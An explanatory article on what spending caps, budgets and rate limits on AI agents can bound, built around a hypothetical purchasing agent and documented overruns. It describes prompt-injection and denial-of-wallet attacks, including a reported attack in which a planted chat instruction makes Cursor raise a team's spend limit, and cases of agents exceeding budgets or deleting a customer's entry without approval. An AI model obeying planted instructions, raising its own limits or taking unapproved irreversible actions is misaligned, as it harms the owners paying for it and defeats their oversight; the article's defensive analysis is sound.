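# What budgets, rate limits and spending caps on AI agents can and cannot bound

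## What these limits are and what they are meant to bound

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with little or no human approval of each one. Much of what an agent does can be counted. It uses computing time and model tokens (the units of text by which providers measure and bill the use of a language model), sends requests to other services and, increasingly, pays for things. Budgets, rate limits and spending caps limit these activities so that the people who run the agent can work out beforehand how much damage a fault or an attack could do. How well they can work this out depends mostly on where the limit is applied and on whether the harm comes from an activity that is counted.

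Definitions of an agent differ, so the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents by their common features, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal set by a user. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it works out its own route to the goal. Numerical limits restrict the action-space, so giving an agent a card with a $200 limit instead of a $20,000 limit does not necessarily make it less autonomous.

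An agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, then writes a request to an outside program or service, naming an operation (such as sending an email) and its details (the address and the text). This request is called a tool call. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to what the model reads next. As Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents*, nobody fixes the sequence of calls in advance. The text that shapes it includes retrieved documents and other material that strangers may have written, so a stranger can steer the agent by planting instructions in a document. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. A run can also become expensive without an attacker. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports research by Forcepoint, a data-security company, which warns that one simple request can set off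 tens or hundreds of further operations and that a badly configured automation is enough to run up a large bill.

### A purchasing agent

A hypothetical company of twenty people uses an agent to buy its supplies. The agent watches stock levels, compares suppliers, places orders and records deliveries. It runs on a model account capped at $40 a day. It pays with a virtual card (a card number without a physical card) limited to $200 a purchase and $1,000 a month. It can send 10 emails a minute, with bursts of up to 20. It can also add, change and delete entries in the stock database.

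The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber-security agencies co-wrote, describes a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because they carry the agent's trusted identity, so the organisation is slow to notice the attack.

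An agent's blast radius is the most harm it can do, through error or misuse, before it stops or somebody stops it. Detection time is the time from the start of the harmful behaviour until that stop. Muruaga defines blast radius slightly differently, as the set of resources an agent can still reach, given its permissions and what remains of an allowance, but an owner choosing a spending cap needs it expressed as a loss, in money where possible. Numerical limits are only some of the ways to keep the blast radius small. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested layers of containment that run from a sandbox around the running program, through restrictions on files and network access, to rate limits and budget caps. Each layer reduces the agent's usefulness as well as the damage it can do.

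### Kinds of limit

A total cap, or budget, limits the total an agent spends or uses over a task or a period, such as the $40 a day and the $1,000 a month. A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take, or how much of a resource it can use, per unit of time, such as the 10 emails a minute. A per-action limit restricts the size of one action, such as the $200 a purchase.

None of these limits is enough on its own. With only the $200 limit, the agent could make any number of $200 purchases. With only the $1,000 cap, one mistaken order could use up the whole month's budget. With only a rate limit, total spending can keep growing until someone intervenes.

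What a limit can bound also depends on which resource it counts. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an internal budget, chiefly the model tokens that the agent's reasoning consumes, from an external budget of money, time or stock that its actions commit. An email that orders a pallet of the wrong goods may cost a few cents in model tokens, so the $40 cap on the model account does almost nothing to limit the agent's effect on the company's finances.

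The last distinction is between hard limits, which block any action that would exceed them, and soft limits, which only warn or instruct. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, measured the difference on a coding agent that had to repair 136 faulty Python functions, four times each, for a total of 544 runs per condition. With no budget, the agent used an average of 10,088 model tokens per run. When the prompt stated a total budget of 1,532 tokens but nothing enforced it, the average was 9,281, six times the stated budget. In 121 of those runs, the agent continued until it hit a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens that the prompt did not mention. When the surrounding software blocked any call that might take the run past 1,532 tokens, the average fell to about 600.

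Enforcement in that experiment lowered the share of runs that ended in a working repair from 73.5% to 53.5%. The main model was a fairly small open one, the tasks were short, and the budget sentence stated the limit without ordering the model to keep to it. A stronger model under a firmer instruction might well keep closer to the limit. It would still have to judge its own spending, and the evidence from larger models is discouraging. Lin and colleagues had five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, estimate partway through a task how much more budget they needed. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all twenty combinations of model and test environment.

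A limit can also be described as hard when no code enforces it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, set out to guarantee an agent's maximum spending before a run begins. When they applied their checks to their own work, they found six instances of a bound that they had declared in a readable place but enforced nowhere.

### Where somebody can enforce a limit

A limit is easiest to write in the prompt, the instructions that the model reads, but it is also weakest there because it is always soft.

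A programmer can instead put a counter in the ordinary code that runs the agent's loop. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, describes several such tools, including a circuit breaker called AgentGuard that raises an error once spending crosses a threshold. The counter can refuse a call, so the limit is hard for every call that goes through it. But a programming mistake can leave some calls uncounted, parallel parts of the agent can draw on the same allowance at once, and an agent with permission to edit files and run commands may be able to change the counter.

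A proxy is a relay between the agent and the services it uses. The company keeps the real passwords and access keys on the proxy and gives the agent only a key to the proxy. The proxy counts the agent's calls and can refuse them. This puts the counter out of the agent's reach, provided the agent has no other route to the services and has not found a real key.

Outside the company's own machines, the service provider can enforce a limit on the account. Amazon's and OpenAI's model services offer such controls, including OpenAI's cap on the length of a single response. The bank that issued a payment card can decline a purchase. Khan also mentions a payment provider, ATXP, that returns a standard "payment required" error when the agent's wallet is empty. In the invented company, the model provider enforces the $40 limit, the card issuer enforces both card limits, and the email service enforces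 the sending rate, but nobody enforces a limit on the stock database.

### Why a limit outside the agent's reach holds

Suppose a card issuer keeps a running total *s*, which starts at zero, and a cap *B*. It approves a request for an amount *a* only if *s* + *a* ≤ *B*, and then adds *a* to *s*. No approval can take the total above *B*, so it stays at or below *B* after any sequence of requests. The agent's reasons don't affect this bound, because the issuer applies the same check whether a request results from an honest error, a planted instruction or an attempt at theft.

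Muruaga makes a similar point about permissions. An attacker may trick an agent into leaking documents through an external email tool, but only if the agent has that tool. For the same reason, he says an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is not equivalent to an approval check in separate software.

A limit enforced outside the model determines which actions can get through, but not how often they do. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test in which attackers used instructions to try to misdirect two open models, while an outside monitor checked each proposed action against a fixed policy. The attacks succeeded 2 times out of 156 with the smaller model and 12 times out of 156 with the larger one. All the successful attacks came from one task, falsifying content, which the policy permitted.

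The argument depends on conditions, some of which appear in *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing rules on agents' actions. The agent may submit calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals, and the monitor and the path to it need protection from tampering. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies older criteria from computer security to agents and concludes that only a check outside the model can be impossible to bypass, and then only for the path that it covers. The card limit covers purchases with that card, but not goods that the agent orders by email for payment on invoice. *Ring-0 by Default* also warns that planted text can reach a monitor that is itself an AI model, because the monitor reads the text of the action it judges. A counter that adds up dollars does not have this weakness.

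The amount must also be known, or safely overestimated, when the request arrives. If the true cost is known only afterwards, spending can exceed the cap before the cap takes effect, and the excess is called the overshoot.

An unspent budget also does not give an agent permission to act. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, makes the budget one of several conditions that must all hold for an operation to proceed, because "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures". If the purchasing agent has $800 left this month, that is no reason to let it buy from an unknown supplier.

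### The basic inequality

The pieces so far combine into a bound on the loss. Number the agent's channels 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *k*. Suppose that channel *i* lets through at most nᵢ actions before the agent stops, and that no single action on it does more than hᵢ of harm. The harm through channel *i* is then a sum of at most nᵢ terms, none larger than hᵢ, so it cannot exceed nᵢ × hᵢ. Adding up the channels gives

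total loss ≤ n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + … + nₖhₖ

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the blast radius, and usually a loose one, because it assumes that every action is the worst of its kind. If an email tool fails after the monitor has allowed a call, the email may or may not have been sent, so *Agenra* counts the attempt against the quota regardless of the outcome. An owner who counted only confirmed successes could get an nᵢ that is too low.

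hᵢ has to cover the harm of an action given everything the agent has done before it. Reading a confidential document may harm nobody, and emailing an outsider may be harmless, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the document. This is Muruaga's standard example of permitted actions that combine into a forbidden result. The bound will be false if the hᵢ for email reflects only the typical message, or if the bound leaves out a channel.

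A spending cap bounds the total paid through its channel, however many purchases make it up, so the card's term is $1,000 a month and nobody has to estimate n or h. The $200 per-purchase limit keeps any one mistaken purchase small. It also means that the agent needs at least five purchases to exhaust the month's money, which gives somebody a chance to notice.

The money an agent spends can differ from the harm it causes. A wrong delivery costs less than its price if the supplier takes it back, and more if it halts production. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) make this distinction for their own design, a ledger that charges each action with an estimate of the loss that would remain after recovery. The ledger guarantees that the total charges stay within the budget, but whether the actual loss does too depends on the accuracy of the estimates. They classify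 ordinary quotas and rate limits as controls that only "cap a known counter".

A rate limit gives a value for nᵢ only when combined with a detection time. At 10 emails a minute, an agent that goes wrong can send roughly 600 messages in an hour, apart from the opening burst, and about 36,000 over a 60-hour weekend. Halving the rate and halving the detection time have nearly the same effect on that number. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents with a breaker that halts everything at a set level of loss. Losses ended at 1.03 times that level when the breaker received information instantly, and at 2.2 times when the information arrived fifty time steps late.

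If hᵢ has no known ceiling, the inequality gives no bound for that channel unless the channel is closed (nᵢ = 0). Cutting the email rate from 10 a minute to one a day still leaves the term unbounded, because the first message may be the ruinous one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a mathematical study of run-time checks on agents, offers guarantees that are similarly limited. They hold relative to the fixed tests that somebody has defined and fall short of "universal semantic safety". Software can check a limit of ten messages exactly, but checking for "no harmful messages" requires a judgement about content.

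### Which losses the purchasing agent's limits meter

| Channel | What the limit counts | Most it lets through | What escapes the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model account | Dollars billed | $1,240 in a 31-day month | Effects of the actions the model chooses |
| Virtual card | Dollars paid by card | $1,000 a month | Orders on invoice; damage from wrong goods |
| Email | Messages | About 600 an hour, plus the burst | Everything the messages promise or reveal |
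| Stock database | Nothing | No figure | Every wrong or missing entry |

Only the first two limits are set in dollars. Together they allow a loss of $2,240 in a 31-day month, not counting any overshoot, and a company of twenty people can probably absorb that.

The email limit counts messages, but the company's loss depends on what is in them. One message could place a $30,000 order on invoice with a supplier who knows the company and ships without asking. Neither card limit would apply, because no card is involved, and the order would count as one of the ten messages the agent may send that minute. Another message could forward the price list to a competitor. The rate limit does help against floods, such as the same complaint going out to every supplier several hundred times, because the damage then comes from many messages that each do modest harm.

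For the database, the inequality has no n, and h is hard to estimate. A single command can change every entry. Staff may then sell goods the company does not have, or reorder goods that already fill the shelves, and the losses reach the accounts later, through other people's decisions. Unmetered harm of this kind has already happened. In an August 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list as one step in completing its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Deleting one name would not trigger a card spending cap or a limit of ten actions a minute.

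## Capping model tokens, compute and the bills for them

The model account is the easiest of the purchasing agent's channels to cap, because the most the company can lose through it is the bill. But providers charge for the tokens a model reads and, usually at a higher price, for the tokens it writes, and nobody knows how many it will write until it has finished. Software that enforces a cap therefore has to either estimate a call's cost beforehand or act on a cost the company already owes.

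### Counting, checking and reserving

The simplest method is to count after each call. The software reads the number of billable tokens from the response and adds their price to the day's total. Once the total reaches the cap, the software refuses further calls. If the total is $39.99 when the purchasing agent makes a call that costs $0.60, the day ends at $40.59. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a relay that works this way, where a developer who has passed the cap gets an error on the next request.

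A programmer can instead have the software check before each call. It estimates the most the call could cost and sends it only if the total plus the estimate stays within the cap. At $39.99, it would refuse the $0.60 call. As long as the agent makes one call at a time and the estimates are high enough, the total never passes $40. But the total changes only when a response comes back, so if several calls start together, each is checked against the same total, and they can all pass even if together they exceed the cap.

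Reservation closes this gap. Before sending a call, the software checks the budget and sets aside the call's maximum cost in a single step that no other call can interrupt. When the response arrives, the software settles the call by replacing the reserved amount with the real cost and returning the difference to the budget.

In symbols, let *S* be the settled spending, *R* the sum of the reservations still open, *B* the cap and *m* the maximum cost of a new call. The software approves the call only if

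*S* + *R* + *m* ≤ *B*

and then adds *m* to *R*. When the call ends at a cost of *c*, the software subtracts *m* from *R* and adds *c* to *S*. As with the card issuer's running total, approval cannot take *S* + *R* above *B*. Settlement cannot raise it either, because *c* is at most *m*. Spending therefore stays within the cap however many calls run at once.

The maximum cost of a call is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the caller's limit on output tokens times the output price. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a call that sends 70,000 tokens and allows 10,000 in reply costs at most $0.35 + $0.25 = $0.60. If the model writes only 2,000 tokens, the call costs $0.40 and the remaining $0.20 goes back to the budget.

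Khan tested what happens without the uninterruptible step. Three calls, each costing 23 thousandths of a cent, ran in parallel under a cap of 60 thousandths. The program checked the total before each call but recorded the cost afterwards, so all three calls passed the check and spending reached 69 in all 30 runs. When Khan added a reservation of 31 per call and a lock (a device that makes other calls wait their turn), the software allowed one call and refused the other two, and no run exceeded the cap.

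If the software crashes after sending a call but before settlement, it can't tell whether the provider did the work and billed for it. Zhang's Agent libOS records the intended call and makes the reservation before sending it. After a crash, the system marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly resend the call. The cautious choice for a budget is to keep the reservation open until the provider's records show what happened.

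A rented machine keeps costing money after an agent starts it, without making any further requests that software could refuse. The budget reserved for it therefore has to cover the hourly price times the longest permitted running time, and something outside the agent has to shut the machine down when that time is up. A machine at $3 an hour with an eight-hour limit needs a reservation of $24.

### How far spending can pass the cap

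If the software doesn't reserve money for each call before sending it, the overshoot depends on how many calls have been sent but not yet settled and how much each can cost. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent a fraction of a cent less than $40 and starts eight calls at once, each costing up to $0.60. A counter that checks only whether the total has reached $40 allows all eight, so spending can exceed the cap by up to 8 × $0.60 = $4.80. A counter that adds an estimate of $0.60 before comparing allows all eight only if the recorded total is $39.40 or less, so the worst overshoot is $4.20. If the software reserves $0.60 for each call, then at $39.40 it allows one call and refuses the other seven.

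A company can probably live with an overshoot of $4.80. Late totals are more serious. If whatever enforces the cap learns of spending only after a delay, the agent can go on spending for the whole of that delay after it has used up the budget:

overshoot ≤ highest spending rate × delay

At $2 a minute and with totals that arrive six hours late, that comes to $2 × 360 = $720, or eighteen times the daily cap. A ten-minute delay would reduce it to $20. The rate in this formula has to be the highest the account permits, because an agent that normally spends $2 an hour may spend $2 a minute once it is stuck in a loop, which is when the cap matters. A local counter with reservation avoids the delay because it does not wait for the bill.

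### Budget overruns in open-source frameworks

Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed overruns gives some idea of how agents exceed their budgets. It draws on 21 open-source projects with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each project either offered a budget setting or had a reported issue about overspending. Khan searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates and kept the 110 that described a loss, a specific mechanism or a known weakness. The 63 confirmed cases are overruns that users reported, with quoted evidence. The other 47 entries include 28 gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged and 14 requests for budget features.

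Khan grouped all 110 entries by mechanism, so the counts include some that are not confirmed overruns. The largest group, with 27 entries, is retry loops, in which an agent or its framework repeats a failing call and the company pays for every attempt. Another 22 entries involve costs the operator could not properly see. In 13, the context (the text the model reads at each step) kept growing.

Growing context is expensive because the model rereads all of it at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 100,000 tokens at step 50 and about 2.6 million over all fifty steps. Over a hundred steps it reads about 10.1 million, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the input. Providers' discounts for recently read text lower the bill, but the input still grows in this way. In one of Khan's cases, a component that observed the agent's activity used up to 2 million tokens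 in a single call.

One user reported the largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150, which dominates the catalogue's monetary total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a loop in the process that condenses long conversations. Losses could be higher than these, because the catalogue leaves out closed products and anything that companies recorded only internally, where larger accounts are likely to be.

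The catalogue also cannot show how common overruns are, since Khan selected projects partly because they had shown signs of the problem. Khan also checked 20 popular projects without filtering for budget terms and found qualifying reports in 12, but one person classified them and much of the evidence was only a title and a first comment. The mechanism counts are even less reliable. Khan, the catalogue's only author, and a second rater classified the entries independently. They agreed well on each entry's type (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but only moderately on the mechanisms (0.44). So although the catalogue is good evidence that retry loops cause overruns in independently developed frameworks, it is poor evidence that they cause twice as many as growing context does.

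LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, can cap the number of steps or turns, but a step has no fixed price, so these caps don't bound spending. Khan tested the three step limits, along with two tools that count dollars after each call, on a retry loop with a two-cent cap. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's own reservation software never did. In a related test across several providers, spending under the step limits reached 1,395% of the dollar cap.

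Khan acknowledges that thirty nearly identical runs are not thirty independent pieces of evidence, but a further 160 runs with more varied model output also produced no overshoot. Khan wrote the software in a programming language that rejects certain accounting mistakes before the program runs. For a single agent, a four-line counter in ordinary Python, using the same cost estimates, kept to the cap just as well. The language helps when several agents draw on one budget and a programmer forgets the lock.

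### What reservation costs and what it misses

A reservation must be at least as large as the real cost, so a cautious estimate will usually be too high. Khan's default method estimates the input tokens from the request's length in bytes and applies a safety margin. It set aside four to six times what calls cost. The average over 5,190 calls was 6.2 times and the median was 2.5, so the ratio must have been much higher for some calls.

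The unspent part of a reservation is released at settlement, but nobody can use it until then. If the purchasing agent reserves $0.60 for each call and each actually costs $0.12, eight calls in progress tie up $4.80 to spend $0.96. Near the cap, the software also refuses calls that would have fitted within it. In a live test with 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents, Khan's software completed 22 tasks and refused 18, spending just over four cents and leaving about a fifth of the budget unused.

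Better estimates reduce the waste. An adaptive version of Khan's estimator lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the real cost. Asking the provider to count the input tokens first brought the median reservation close to the real cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. That delay would hardly matter when an agent is ordering printer paper, but it would matter more when an agent makes hundreds of short calls while a customer waits.

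The proof that spending stays within the cap fails if a call can cost more than its reservation. Khan reports that this happens with reasoning models, which work through a problem in text that the user may never see. Providers bill for this text, and Khan puts it at 5 to 50 times the volume of the visible answer. If the output limit in the formula for *m* covers only the visible answer, *m* omits the cost of the hidden tokens. The remedy is to set the provider's separate limit on reasoning tokens and add the full price of that allowance to *m*. At $25 per million tokens, an allowance of 20,000 reasoning tokens adds $0.50 to the $0.60 in the earlier example. If the provider's output limit already includes reasoning, the formula needs no extra term.

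At settlement, the software relies on the usage figures that the provider returns with each response, and these can be incomplete, for instance when a user cancels a response halfway. Khan simulated a provider that reported only a fifth of true usage, and all 1,000 sessions overshot, by an average of 138%. When the software corrected its total against the true bill after every three calls, 593 sessions still overshot, but the average overshoot fell to 23%. An under-report that large is improbable, but the simulation shows the value of regularly comparing the local total with the bill.

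### What the providers' own limits do

A provider's limit also covers calls that bypass the company's own counter, but not every apparent limit blocks calls. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a notification while calls continue, from hard limits, which return an error. The customer has to switch on the hard limit; entering a monthly figure is not enough. Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Mistral AI's *Usage limits* both describe spending limits that cause the provider to refuse requests.

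Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* introduced monthly caps on a project's use of its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes similar caps for a few other services, including Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs. Cursor's *Spend limits* explains the version for its coding tool, which charges for model use beyond a subscription.

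| Control | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Organisation or project | Notification; calls continue |
| OpenAI hard limit | Organisation or project | Requests fail |
| Anthropic spend limit | Organisation or workspace | Requests fail |
| Anthropic gateway | Each developer | The next request fails |
| Mistral AI spending limit | Workspace | Requests fail |
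| Google project spend cap | One project's Gemini use | New Gemini requests fail |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project | New requests fail; those in flight finish |
| Cursor spend limit | User or team, depending on the plan | Paid extra use stops |

Even controls that refuse requests can act late. OpenAI warns that enforcement is not instantaneous and that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit. Google says its Gemini caps lag by about ten minutes and holds the customer responsible for charges that accrue in that time. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported that charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes, even after deleting all the account's access keys; at that rate, a ten-minute delay would cost $100.

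Google Cloud can enforce its spending cap quickly because it uses cost estimates at list price, without discounts. Actual costs usually appear in the billing report within a day but can take more than 24 hours, so an owner who watches only that report may be a day behind the cap. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford. The cap does not stop storage or machines that are already running, so customers continue to be charged for them.

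*Two Clicks to $1M*, by the security company OX Security, criticised Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, for having no built-in spending cap by default. Amazon replied that this was not a security issue, and that customers can use its service quotas and its budgeting tool. According to Khan, that tool can revoke access automatically when spending reaches a threshold. But the customer has to configure it, and because it relies on recorded spending, it acts too late to prevent spending that has not yet been recorded.

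Most of these limits apply per calendar month, so they are an imperfect substitute for the purchasing agent's limit of $40 a day. If the company set a single monthly limit of $1,240, a runaway agent could spend all of it on the first morning. It could also spend $1,240 on the last day of one month and another $1,240 the next day. A company that wants a daily limit may need its own proxy or a product such as Anthropic's gateway, which can cap spending by the day, week or month.

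Providers also set their own account limits, which rise as customers pay more. A copy of Google's billing page in Tech Dev Notes (2026) lists a cap of $250 for a newly linked billing account. The cap rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to at least $20,000 after $1,000 and thirty days. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that the company automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they spend more. A small company that has set no limit itself might be well protected by such a cap in its first week, then lose most of that protection as the cap rises automatically.

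A provider can also change what a limit does. In *15th May 2024*, Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's promise to reject requests above a project's monthly cap, and welcomed it as a way to make public demonstrations safe. A user later wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that support staff had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications. By May 2026, users in another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, were reporting that the setting had disappeared. OpenAI's documentation now describes hard limits again. These forum posts are users' accounts, but a company that set a cap in 2024 could have been wrong, for part of the time since, to assume that it still blocked requests.

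### Running up somebody else's bill

Attackers cause some overruns deliberately. In a denial-of-wallet attack, they try to make the victim pay for as much use as possible. They might use prompt injection, planting an instruction for an agent to reread a long file or repeat a search indefinitely, and each call would look like ordinary work. A compromised tool can have the same effect by returning very long results, since the victim is billed for the tokens the agent reads.

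An attacker can also steal an access key. The thief then has a motive beyond causing damage, because the victim's account pays for the thief's own use of the models. OX Security reports that sellers offer such keys on underground forums. A counter inside the agent's software does not count these calls, so the provider's limit is the one that matters. A user in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* points out that the best time for a thief to strike under a monthly limit is the start of the month, when the whole allowance is still available.

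Reservation bounds the loss from a planted instruction just as it does the loss from a bug, provided the estimates hold. Khan warns that an attacker could craft inputs that cost more than an estimator tuned on ordinary text would predict. An exact token count from the provider is therefore safer than a guess based on the request's length.

A hard cap limits what the victim pays, but it also gives the attacker a way to stop the service. An attacker who uses up the purchasing agent's $40 by nine in the morning shuts it down for the day. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt customers' live services, and Cursor's *Model controls, spend management, and usage analytics* announced in May 2026 that administrators could choose soft limits to avoid blocking users. A soft limit keeps people working but leaves the bill unbounded. Separate hard limits for separate projects are often a better compromise,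 because an attack on one project's key leaves the others running, as long as the organisation's overall limit has room.

### Caps that are missing, refill or move

The largest reported overspend, if the account is accurate, resulted from a missing cap. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* relays an Axios report that an unnamed company spent roughly $500 million on Anthropic's Claude models in a month after failing to set limits for its employees. The figure is weak evidence because the company has not been identified or confirmed it, and it covers a whole workforce's use rather than one runaway agent.

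Smaller cases are better documented, and in two of them the account topped up automatically. A prepaid balance is a hard cap because calls stop when the money runs out, but automatic top-ups remove that cap. The owner can then lose the starting balance plus every top-up, and this total has no limit unless somebody restricts the number of top-ups or the payment card is declined.

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran up a bill of just under $500 on his account. He had left it running on a computer at home while he travelled in Europe. After a fault erased his earlier chats, he asked it to revive a project, and it got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data again and again. OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. Each charge was small enough to look harmless, and a poor connection kept him from checking on the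 agent. He had never limited how often the account could top up automatically, and OpenAI gave no refund.

Mint reports a similar case at the software company Maxio. Its chief executive, Branden Jenkins, discovered that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000. His account bought credit $1,000 at a time without asking for approval. Many of his staff needed permission to exceed their spending limits, but he had no such limit. The sum was probably not serious for his company, but the same settings could have cost much more over an unattended fortnight.

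The size of each automatic top-up matters less than whether there is a ceiling on the total. Anthropic lets customers choose a minimum balance and a target, and charges the card to restore the target when the balance falls below the minimum. It does not refund purchased credit. A customer who wants the balance to act as a cap can switch off automatic top-ups, but the agent will then stop when the credit runs out.

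A new developer at OX Security used up the company's monthly Cursor budget within hours. When Cursor notified him, he found in his settings that he could raise the whole team's limit to more than $1 million, although he was not an administrator. The administrator received no notice of the change.

The researchers then demonstrated an attack on this weakness. A team member clicks a link that places an instruction in Cursor's chat, opens the team's billing page, raises the limit and saves it. A second link starts an endless series of expensive requests. The attacker doesn't need access to the team's account, because everything happens under the login of the person who clicked. The loss could reach the new limit of $1 million or more.

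OX Security notified Cursor on 3 December 2025 and had received no answer when it published its findings. The problem is now only partly fixed. On Cursor's newer plan, The X Subscription, only administrators can change a team's limit. On its older Teams and Enterprise plans, any team member can still change it unless the setting "Only Admins Can Edit Usage Settings" is on. A company on an older plan would need to check that setting before treating the cap as hard.

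OX Security praised OpenAI and Anthropic for keeping such controls away from ordinary users. But the user who started the forum thread on OpenAI's project limits reported being able to edit a limit while the page displayed a notice that only owners could do so. Another unconfirmed report, *Cursor Team Spend Limit keeps auto-increasing despite fixed setting*, describes a team limit that rose by itself about once an hour.

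Administrators can also weaken a cap, sometimes by accident. If someone lifts a Google Cloud cap after it has taken effect, the cap does not act again that month unless an administrator also sets a higher amount. An owner who lifts it to finish one urgent job may have no cap for the rest of the month. Moving a project to a different billing account deletes its caps. An agent that manages cloud services may have permission to do either, so its login should have no rights over billing.

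## Limiting how fast an agent can act

The cap on the model account does little to restrict the purchasing agent's emails. The email service has its own limit of 10 messages a minute, with bursts of up to 20. How many messages a faulty agent can send under that limit depends on how the service counts them and how long the agent runs before somebody stops it.

### The bucket limit

An email service can limit how fast messages are sent by using an imaginary bucket that holds up to 20 permits. Each message uses one permit, and the service adds 10 a minute, discarding any that don't fit. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses the next message or makes it wait. Programmers call this the token-bucket algorithm. Its tokens are unrelated to model tokens, so "bucket limit" is a less confusing name.

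Let *b* be the burst size (the most permits the bucket can hold) and *r* the refill rate. At the start of any period of length *T*, the bucket holds at most *b* permits, and the service adds at most *rT* more before the period ends. Since every action uses a permit,

actions in time *T* ≤ *b* + *rT*

An agent reaches this maximum if it starts with a full bucket, uses the whole burst at once and then uses each new permit as it arrives.

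The purchasing agent can therefore send 20 + 10 × 10 = 120 messages in ten minutes and 20 + 10 × 60 = 620 in an hour. If the company halves the rate to 5 a minute, the hourly figure falls to 320. If it keeps the rate but stops the agent after 30 minutes, the figure is also 320, because the bound depends on rate multiplied by time. Neither change quite halves the total, because the burst of 20 stays the same. The burst is a larger share of the total when somebody stops the agent sooner. After one minute, it accounts for 20 of the 30 possible messages.

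Lowering the rate slows the agent down even when it is working properly, while faster detection requires staff or monitoring software. The company also knows the rate exactly but can only estimate the detection time. To limit the agent to 620 messages over an unattended 60-hour weekend through the rate alone, the company would have to allow only one message every six minutes.

### Fixed windows and resets

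Some services use a simpler method, the fixed window. The software counts actions from the start of each minute, hour or day and resets the count when the next one begins. A limit of 600 messages an hour therefore allows an agent to send 600 just before eleven o'clock and another 600 just after, for a total of 1,200 in a few seconds. A rolling window prevents this by counting the actions in the 60 minutes before each request, but the software has to record when each action took place.

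A short window keeps the burst around a reset small but allows a large total over a day, and a long window does the reverse. A service can use both, as Stripe does. According to Stripe's *Rate limits*, the payments company allows 10 new invoices a minute for each subscription, but only 20 a day. With only the per-minute limit, a faulty program could create 14,400 invoices in a day for one subscription.

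Any cap that resets automatically is a rate limit over longer periods. The purchasing agent's model account has a cap of $40 a day, so the agent can spend $80 within minutes around midnight and about $14,600 in a year. A monthly card cap works the same way. If nobody notices a problem, the total keeps growing with every reset. A cap limits the total no matter how long a problem goes unnoticed only if a person must renew it once it is used up.

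### Misuse that stays under the limit

Suppose a planted instruction makes the purchasing agent forward one customer's order to an outsider every day. The email limit allows more than 14,000 messages a day, so it never blocks these emails, and after a year the outsider has 365 orders. A lower limit would help only if it were below the agent's ordinary traffic, and then the agent could not do its job.

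Slow misuse tends to last longer. An agent that floods suppliers with messages soon hits the limit, and the email service can alert somebody when it starts refusing messages. One extra message a day causes no refusals and looks like normal work. An attacker who sends a tenth as many messages but goes unnoticed for ten times as long does as much harm, so a lower limit doesn't necessarily reduce the harm when the attacker can adapt to it.

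### Limits that protect the provider

Most services that an agent calls already have rate limits, but the provider usually sets them to protect its own capacity. Stripe says its limits exist to keep its service stable and prevent abuse. It allows 100 requests a second per account and 15 requests a second, or 54,000 an hour, to create payouts, which are transfers from a Stripe balance to a bank account. Stripe tries to set its limits high enough that legitimate payment traffic never reaches them. That is sensible for a company with very large customers, but a business that makes five payouts a week gets almost no protection from them.

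The effect of a rate limit also depends on whether the provider counts requests per account or per access key. Stripe's general limit covers the whole account, so a company's runaway agent could use up the allowance that the company's website needs to take payments. If a service counts per key instead, an agent with two keys has twice the allowance.

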